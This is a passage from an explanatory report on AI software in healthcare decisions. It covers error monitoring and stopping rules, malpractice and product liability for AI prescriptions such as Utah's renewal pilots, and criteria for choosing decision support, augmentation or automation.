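A sample therefore detects common faults much better than rare ones. Even when there are 20 errors, the sample contains only two on average, and the other 18 patients benefit only if the clinic searches for similar cases. The clinic could also check more of the decisions where an error would do most harm, such as renewals for patients with kidney disease. It should still keep the random sample, because those cases alone can't show how often the software is wrong overall.

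Software can **drift**, becoming less accurate without anybody changing it. This can happen when a new drug that raises potassium comes onto the market, a laboratory starts reporting results in different units, or the clinic takes on older patients. The vendor may also update the underlying language model. Errors can take months to show, but other signs appear sooner. If a renewal service that normally approves 72 requests in 100 approves 85 one week, someone should find out why before a patient is harmed. For an insurer, a sudden rise in refusals or successful appeals would be a similar warning.

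A stopping rule sets in advance which result will halt the software. Suppose a clinic accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 100 random decisions a week. If it stops the software whenever a weekly check finds four or more errors, it will stop about once a year by chance, even while the true rate is still 1%. If the true rate rises to 5%, the clinic has a 74% chance of detecting the problem in any given week. Stopping at three errors raises that chance to 88% but causes about four false alarms a year. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much disruption a stop causes.

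Stopping the software can also harm patients, because someone whose renewal is on hold may run out of tablets. The rule should therefore also cover where waiting requests go, who can stop the software without asking permission, and what evidence would justify restarting it. It is best written before the launch, because once a clinic has dismissed half its renewal staff, its managers will find it easy to explain away a week of bad results.

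AI agents make it more harmful to discover errors late. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 prescription renewals an hour, a fault makes 5% of them wrong, and nobody notices for eight hours. By then it has issued 800 wrong prescriptions. A doctor who needs three minutes for each case can check 20 an hour, so checking every renewal before it is issued would take 100 doctors.

The clinic could instead hold each hour's prescriptions until three doctors have checked a random 60 of them. If 5% are wrong, the 60 will include at least one error about 95% of the time, and the clinic can stop the batch before it reaches a pharmacy. If only 0.1% are wrong, the 60 will nearly always contain no errors, and about two patients an hour will get a wrong prescription. If even that is too many for a particular drug, the agent would need a doctor's approval for every prescription, or a much lower limit on how fast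 it prescribes.

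## Who is responsible when AI suggests or decides

A patient injured by a wrong prescription can sue for compensation. Under decision support and augmentation, she would normally sue the clinician who made the decision, and often the clinic that employs them. Under automation, there may be no such clinician, and American law has not settled who would be liable instead.

### Four cases

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the treatment fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. It applies to the doctor's decision, so following a program's recommendation is not a defence by itself.

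Suppose software recommends a dose of Baxfendy for a 70-year-old with diabetes, who should take 1 mg according to the labelling.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right (1 mg)** | She takes 1 mg. There is little basis for a claim, even if her potassium rises. | She takes 2 mg. The doctor needs a good reason for the override. |
| **AI is wrong (2 mg)** | She takes 2 mg. The doctor has to explain why nobody noticed her age and diabetes. | She takes 1 mg. The AI's mistake does no harm. |

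Only two of these cases are likely to lead to a lawsuit, and in both the patient took 2 mg. The standard of care is the same in both, but the evidence differs. If the doctor rejected the right dose, the software's log probably contains a warning that the doctor dismissed.

She also has to prove that the higher dose caused her injury. About 65% of the patients who had high potassium on 2 mg would have had it on 1 mg too, judging by the trial rates (6.6% ÷ 10.2%). American civil courts normally ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the harm, so she would need evidence about her own case, such as a normal potassium result on 1 mg before the doctor raised the dose.

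With decision support, the doctor may have a better defence. If an AI summary of the patient's record left out a recent blood test and nothing else suggested a problem, a court might find that the doctor acted reasonably. The patient would then have to claim against the hospital or the software's developer.

The standard of care can also change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using an AI tool once it is accurate and common enough.

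### What mock jurors think

American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Some legal scholars expected them to punish doctors who took unusual advice from software, which would discourage doctors from using it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

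Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, whom they began recruiting in 2023. The table lists both sets of ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | First survey | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
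| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the first survey, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, although the alternative was five times that dose. In the repeat, the two effects were 0.42 and 0.29 points. The first survey's numbers probably overstate how much protection a doctor gets today, but the samples differed, so the drop doesn't prove that AI now impresses people less.

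German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. The doctors were more lenient overall and rated accepting either dose at about 6. They rated rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowest, at 5.31.

Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues added that comparison in a study with more than 1,300 participants (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI, compared with 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI found it but the radiologist disagreed.

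These figures give a radiologist a reason to follow software that is probably wrong. A radiologist who follows wrong advice has a 50% chance of losing in court, and one who rejects right advice has a 73% chance. If either mistake would harm the patient equally, the patient would want the radiologist to reject any advice that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. But following the advice is legally safer unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds 73 ÷ (73 + 50), or about 59%.

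The gap is fairly narrow, and hospitals can narrow it further. According to Penn State, jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein's team then ran a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, again about a missed brain bleed (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*). About 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. But reading every scan twice takes time, and the patient in the scenario was no better off. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading helps the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

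Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do, and Tacconelli and colleagues point out that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study instead.

### When software made the decision

Suppose Utah's renewal software renews a patient's spironolactone for another 90 days, during a phase when no doctor checks renewals first. The software does not receive her last blood test result, which showed high potassium, and she ends up in hospital.

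The developer is the most obvious party to hold liable, because it wrote the questions, set the rules for escalation, and can correct the fault for every patient. In Utah, the developer also runs the service. Elsewhere, a clinic might buy the software and choose which patients use it. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but software isn't an employee, so the patient would probably have to show that the clinic was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software.

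She could also sue the doctor named on the prescription, since Utah's promise not to discipline that doctor doesn't block lawsuits.

She is unlikely to get anything from the state. Governments are usually immune from lawsuits over licensing decisions, and Doctronic promised in its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to protect the state offices from claims arising from its work. Doctronic also accepted full responsibility for monitoring and operating the service.

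That leaves the company and its insurer. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor (Fortune (2026)). This helps, but liability insurance generally pays only what the insured legally owes. If a court decided that the company owed the patient no duty of care, the policy would pay her nothing.

How much the policy protects patients also depends on:

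- whom it insures, since the company, its doctors and an outside developer could each face a claim;
- how much it pays per patient, and in total if one fault injures many people;
- whether it excludes software faults or cyberattacks;
- whether it covers claims that arrive after it ends, which matters because the pilot is temporary and harm from a renewal can take months to appear.

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the cover "contractual", but no clause in the agreement requires it. There is only a general requirement for sufficient "financial resources".

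Patients also accept terms that could make it harder to bring a claim. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post, summarises a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. The article reports that Doctronic's terms deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* allows exceptions to the arbitration requirement and preserves rights that users can't waive.

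Doctronic's terms describe the Utah service as "AI-assisted, physician-authorized", which fits the phase in which doctors approve each renewal. A doctor who authorises a prescription would normally have a duty to the patient. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Doctronic's executives also consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A patient's lawyer could argue that a company practising medicine should meet a doctor's standard of care.

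The patient would need evidence as well. The state's agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth requirement to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic did promise to log every decision for review, so the logs may exist, but she might have trouble getting them.

In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello said the courts haven't settled whether the company is liable for mistakes, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The Utah pilot has been small, and doctors have reviewed the AI's renewals before they reach the pharmacy. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Under retrospective review, prescriptions like those could reach patients.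 Even then, courts may get few chances to rule, because arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent.

### Software as a defective product

A patient who can't prove that anyone was careless may do better by arguing that the software was a defective product. American courts have long hesitated to treat software as a product rather than a service or a source of information, though this may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after a teenager's death. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a companion chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat software that prescribes.

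A wrong answer does not by itself make software defective, since even very good software makes some mistakes. In many states, the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For the spironolactone renewal, she could propose software that retrieves the latest potassium result before approving a renewal. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article notes that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system cannot access.

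Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A developer could make the same argument about software that advises a doctor, but the argument makes little sense when no doctor is involved.

The other doctrine is *preemption*, under which federal law overrides state law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Lighter forms of FDA clearance generally don't, and a developer has no approval to rely on for software that never went through FDA. A developer that avoids FDA review may therefore be giving up a defence.

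European law will be clearer. Member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. Several of the rules matter for medical AI:

- The manufacturer stays responsible for defects that come from updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates, while the software is under its control.
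- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely.
- The company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

The last rule would override a cap on damages like the one in Doctronic's terms, at least for a claim under the directive. But the directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it takes effect through national laws. A patient generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so if her country is late in adopting it, the old rules apply until it does. National law also still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when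 AI is involved, but dropped it in 2025.

### When a suggestion breaks the promotion rules

Drug companies can less easily dispute who is responsible. Suppose a next best action system suggests that a representative discuss Baxfendy as a patient's only blood-pressure drug, and the representative does. An American company is generally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, even if they break its written policy. The representative may lose their job. The vendor is usually responsible only to the company, under their contract, unless it knowingly took part, as Practice Fusion did.

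Managers can also be personally liable. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation of federal drug law can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known about it.

More serious charges usually depend on what people knew or intended. Software has no intent in the legal sense, so prosecutors would look at who set its goals and who saw the results. Failing to check the results is a poor defence. The False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Since September 2024, the Department of Justice has also instructed prosecutors, in its guidance on corporate compliance, to ask how a company monitors and tests its AI.

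If a company's AI agent sends an off-label message on its own, the company is still the sender. It is less clear how a court would establish criminal intent if no employee had read the message or had reason to expect it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame an automated system's failures on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

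One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them just when the speed sensors had failed.

When a doctor signs 200 proposed renewals in 50 minutes, the clinic has chosen the workload and the developer has chosen what appears on the screen, but the doctor's name is on any prescription that harms someone. Doctors can be blamed for following the software, and mock-juror experiments suggest that jurors judge them more harshly for overriding advice that was correct.

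The usual argument for naming a responsible person is that it keeps standards up, as with the qualified person who certifies drug batches in Europe. A doctor who could lose their licence has a reason to read the record and some leverage over a manager who wants faster approvals.

This reply is convincing when the named person can prevent the mistake. The qualified person can refuse to release a batch, and a doctor who has the patient's record and ten minutes to review it can refuse to sign a renewal. A doctor whose name is on renewals that software has already sent can't prevent errors in them, so making that doctor liable does little for safety and may reduce the pressure on the company that could fix the fault. The clinic and the developer could agree in their contracts to pay for harm from decisions that no clinician had a fair chance to check, while the doctor would remain responsible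 for those they had time to check.

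## Which decisions suit which degree of influence

Contracts can settle who pays for a wrong decision, but a good choice between support, augmentation and automation can make wrong decisions rarer. Gartner published a simple rule for this choice along with its definitions. Starita asks how soon a decision is due and how complex it is:

- Automation suits simple decisions due within a few seconds to 15 minutes, where cause and effect are clear. Routing a call in a call centre is a simple decision.
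- Augmentation suits complicated decisions, which take expertise to analyse, such as spotting insurance fraud. It also suits decisions due within minutes or hours.
- Decision support suits complex decisions, where many things affect each other, as in a supply chain disruption. It also suits decisions that aren't urgent.

The rule works well for the call centre. Callers won't wait for a manager to pick a queue, and a wrong transfer delays them by a minute or two.

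It works less well in medicine, mainly because it leaves out the harm a wrong decision can cause. Deciding whether a bag of blood matches a patient's blood group is also simple and must be done within minutes, but a mistake can kill the patient.

The rule also works poorly for simple decisions that can wait. A prescription renewal is usually due in days, so the rule assigns it to decision support. Yet the extra days make automation safer, because a doctor could still catch a mistake before the patient collects the tablets. Starita's rule similarly assigns pay decisions to support because managers have days or weeks to make them, but she adds that experience may give organisations the confidence to automate some of them. When a patient collapses on a ward for no obvious reason, the rule gives conflicting answers, because urgency favours automation and complexity favours support.

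Other Gartner analysts do consider risk. In *The Art of Knowing How to Leverage Decision Intelligence*, Schulte (2021) recommended automating repeatable decisions that an organisation understands well and whose risk it can manage. He would keep people involved when a decision is risky or complicated, or needs a value judgment at the time. An SD Times article on Gartner's later research similarly limits full automation to lower-risk, highly standardised processes, such as small loans and instant car insurance quotes. These are better rules for medicine, though readers must still largely work out for themselves which risks are manageable.

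### Urgency as a reason for regulation

Under Starita's rule, urgency favours letting software decide, but FDA treats urgency as a reason to regulate software more closely, since a hurried clinician can't check the advice. FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends either seeing a surgeon or having conservative treatment for chronic low back pain, as long as a clinician reviews the recommendation. FDA still regulates similar software for back pain after an accident, because the patient may need treatment immediately.

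Starita's rule and FDA's position can both be right, because the rule is about who should decide and FDA's concern is whether anyone should examine the software before it goes on sale. If clinicians have no time to check each decision, software may be the only thing fast enough to make it, and then somebody has to test the software in advance.

Insulin dosing suits automation. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for a clinician to approve one by one. The FDA reviews automated insulin delivery systems before sale, and later glucose readings show whether a dose was too large.

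The right degree of influence is harder to choose for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about 46,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom, and treatment is urgent. The FDA regulates software that raises a sepsis alarm. The evidence on alerts suggests that it would be a mistake for a hospital to go further and let the software order antibiotics by itself.

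The SCREEN trial tested sepsis alerts on 60,055 admissions to five Saudi hospitals. A simple program alerted staff when a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state. Wards switched the alerts on at different times, in random order. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjusting for differences between wards and periods, the researchers estimated that alerts cut the risk of death by 15%. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, so this estimate depends heavily on the adjustment.

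The alerts may also have caused some harm. More patients on wards with alerts started treatment to replace kidney function (4.5% compared with 3.6%), and slightly more caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger.

Staff gave new antibiotics to 81% of the patients who triggered a visible alert. If the software had ordered the drugs automatically, the other 19% would have received them too, and they were probably the patients least likely to need them. Unlike an insulin pump, which gets a new glucose reading every five minutes, the software would have had no quick measurement to show that an order was wrong.

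Other studies of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues) found that deaths fell in all four English hospital groups studied after they introduced digital screening. After adjusting for existing trends and changes in the patients, it found a significant fall linked to the alerts in only one group. FDA has cleared a more sophisticated AI system from Johns Hopkins University, which can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study in which patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so these patients may have differed from the others in other ways.

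For sepsis, a tested alert combined with a clinician who can come immediately seems better than automation. Honeyford and colleagues found that alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available around the clock.

### Criteria beyond time and complexity

Severe or irreversible harm counts against automation, because a program can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices. Utah's acne pilot covers only eight drugs, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. But severe risk alone doesn't rule out automation. Pumps deliver insulin automatically even though an overdose can kill, partly because uncontrolled glucose is dangerous too.

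The suitable degree of influence also depends on whether people would notice a mistake in time to correct it, as they usually do with insulin errors. A wrongly renewed prescription can let potassium rise for weeks without symptoms. Noticing mistakes later may be acceptable when a disease progresses slowly, as in screening for diabetic eye disease.

Nobody can test the software or its reviewers unless someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. A pharmacist can look up a drug interaction, but two experts may never agree on whether a drug caused a collapse. Not every case needs a checkable answer, though. A randomised comparison can measure the average effect of sales visits on prescribing, even when nobody can tell whether one visit changed one doctor's prescribing.

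A good program can still fail if its information is incomplete. Software without access to blood test results can't safely renew a drug when the decision depends on them. An interaction checker with an incomplete list of medicines can still help, since the dangers it finds are real. It becomes risky if doctors assume there are no dangerous interactions whenever it gives no warning.

A program can also work well but serve the wrong goal. Practice Fusion designed its pain alert to increase opioid sales, so a more effective alert would have done more harm. Before automating a decision, a clinic or company should therefore check whether the system's goal matches the patient's interest. A conflict of interest need not rule out all automation, since an insurer's software could still approve care by itself even if it shouldn't refuse care without human review.

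The law may also require a named person's judgment, as it does for batch release in Europe. This limits what a company may do, but it doesn't guarantee that the person exercises any judgment. Luis Wenus, who heads Nolla Health, says prescriptions in the acne pilot will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them. A government can also lift the requirement, as Utah did when it set aside its own law to allow the pilot.

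These criteria don't add up to a score, because only some of them can offset others. Fast feedback can partly make up for severe harm, as it does with insulin, but neither good intentions nor a low price can make up for a missing potassium result.

### Ten decisions

The table applies the criteria to ten decisions. It is analysis, and the law or current practice differs from it in places.

| Decision | Suggested degree | Main reason | What could change it |
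|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a drug-interaction warning | Support | The doctor may have a good reason to combine the drugs | A combination that is never justified, which software could block |
| First prescription | Augmentation | Someone has to make the diagnosis, often by examining the patient | A narrow set of low-risk drugs and conditions |
| Renewal for a stable patient whose drug needs no blood tests | Automation, with escalation | The questions are fairly standard, and delay interrupts treatment | Signs that patients leave out important facts |
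| Renewal of a drug that needs blood tests | Augmentation | Harm can build up without symptoms | Direct access to recent, normal results |
| Insulin dose between meals | Automation | New readings allow quick correction | A failed sensor |
| Scheduling a sales visit | Augmentation | Software that rewards sales may favour off-label prescribers | Regular checks of which doctors it picks |
| Answering a doctor's off-label question to a drug company | Augmentation | A careless answer could be illegal promotion | A close match with an answer that medical staff have approved |
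| Receiving an adverse event report | Automation | Logging too many reports costs little, and losing one can be serious | Evidence that the software misses reports |
| Judging whether a drug caused the harm | Support | Experts disagree, so the answer is hard to check | A reliable independent way to establish causation |
| Batch release | Support | The law gives the decision to people, and unusual combinations of events matter | A change in the law and good evidence on rare faults |

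People disagree about the row on first prescriptions because of the acne pilot. Wenus argues that the possible side effects carry much less risk than those of many other drugs. Nolla's app also offers cheaper access, at about $5 a month, while one visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. However, a custom-mixed cream adds about $50 a month, so a year's treatment may not be cheap. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replies that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own. If it does, he says, it should have to meet the same high standards as people, and he doubts that it can.

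The pilot is defensible because the creams carry little risk, but the software could still get the diagnosis wrong. When software renews a prescription, a doctor has already made the diagnosis. With a first-time patient, the software may accurately score the severity of a rash that only looks like acne and still treat the wrong disease. The patient would lose weeks on a cream that doesn't work, which is tolerable for most rashes but not for a suspicious mole. A good result for acne is therefore weak evidence about first prescriptions in general.

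Whether AI should schedule sales visits without human approval is contested. The argument for allowing it is that a visit harms nobody directly and the doctor can decline it. Requiring a representative to approve each visit may also do little to protect patients, since the company usually wants both the AI and the representative to increase sales.

The case for keeping representatives is that they may know things the software doesn't, and that software that sends its own emails can contact far more doctors than a person can visit. The strength of that case depends largely on whether representatives ever reject a suggestion because it would be bad for patients. If they rarely do, changing what the software is set to optimize would protect patients better than keeping representatives, and the company could then automate the scheduling without losing much.

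### The harm of waiting for a person

Keeping a person in charge can also harm patients. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* notes that slow renewals can interrupt long-term treatment. These delays may get worse as providers retire. KPCW reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Intermountain has an agreement with the state to test AI, so it isn't neutral, but a shortage of clinicians would make it harder to have them approve every routine decision.

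Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 prescription renewal requests a year (all figures here are invented). Software would wrongly renew 20 of them and doctors 10, and each wrong renewal harms one patient. But the doctors are slower, so some patients run out of tablets, and 5% of those patients are harmed. If 200 patients run out, the delay harms 10 of them, and the two options are equally harmful. If more than 200 run out, the software is safer despite making twice as many mistakes, which a clinic would miss if it compared only error rates.

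Patients can also miss treatment because nobody realises they need it. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software read hospital patients' heart tracings and warned the physicians which patients were at high risk of dying, but the physicians still decided what to do. The trial met its primary outcome. A hospital unwilling to automate treatment can therefore still use AI to find patients whom busy staff might overlook.

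### Moving a decision from one degree to another

To move from support to augmentation, a clinic should have evidence that clinicians decide better with a recommendation than with the facts alone, including when the recommendation is wrong. Automation needs stronger evidence because nobody will routinely check each case before the decision takes effect:

- Clinicians who haven't seen the software's answers decide the same cases from full records, and the software makes no more serious mistakes than they do.
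- The software escalates the cases it should not decide, including difficult ones that testers have planted.
- The test is large enough. To show that serious mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a clinic needs about 3,000 cases without any. If one occurs, it needs about 4,700.
- Somebody can stop the software, and enough staff are available to take over.

Nolla's plan relies on much smaller numbers. Its first phase covers 100 patients and its second 400, HealthDay reports. If none of the first 500 patients had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. Those results may be enough for acne creams, because serious problems are unlikely, but they would be far too little evidence for drugs that prevent blood clots.

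Utah has improved on the Doctronic pilot in one respect. The state's medical licensing board chose the physician who oversees Nolla's reviews, so the company doesn't evaluate its software entirely on its own. August AI and Expect Fitness, which run the state's other new pilots, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

Evidence about one decision shouldn't automatically count for another, even within the same product. A company that adds tablets to a list of creams, or replaces the underlying language model, has to show again that the software is good enough.

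Moving a decision back toward human control should take less evidence than automating it. A lost connection to the laboratory is enough reason to stop automatic renewals that depend on blood tests, even if nobody has been harmed. So is a serious mistake of a kind the software was supposed to escalate. The clinic doesn't have to withdraw the whole system. Utah, for example, kept the Doctronic pilot but dropped two drugs from its list.

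A clinic can also move a decision from augmentation back to support. If doctors keep accepting wrong recommendations planted to test them, the clinic could hide the recommendation and show only the patient's history and test results. Removing the doctors instead would be a mistake unless the software has passed the tests for automation, because poor review is not evidence that the software is good.

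### Accuracy, and decisions that might stay with people

Starita expects automation to reach more complex decisions as technology advances. A moral argument supports automating a decision when software is measurably more accurate than doctors. If doctors make 20 serious mistakes in 10,000 cases and software makes 10, keeping the doctors means ten more patients come to harm, so anyone who wants to keep them has to identify a benefit that offsets that harm.

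ICT&health reports that researchers at Harvard Law School and commentators in the *New England Journal of Medicine* consider even a routine prescription renewal a clinical decision, and would limit autonomous AI to clearly defined, low-risk situations. This limit is sensible while software often lacks information such as recent blood tests. Most of the objection to automation would disappear if a program had that information and good trials showed that it used the information better than doctors do.

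Other decisions depend on the patient's values. An 82-year-old may prefer slightly higher blood pressure to a tablet that makes her dizzy, and no test can show that she is wrong. More accurate predictions would help her choose, but she would still have to decide which outcome she prefers. This is mainly a reason to leave the decision to the patient, since a doctor can misjudge what she wants as easily as software can.

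People should probably also make the decisions to deny care, because the patient may need to explain something that isn't in the record. Having people review only appeals would protect few patients, since most never appeal.

One reason for having a qualified person certify each batch of a drug is accountability, and this is the hardest argument to assess. If software became better than any qualified person at recognising bad batches, a company could let the software block any batch but require a person to release one. This would keep the accountability and most of the software's accuracy. Some good batches would then wait for further tests, which could harm patients if the drug were in short supply.
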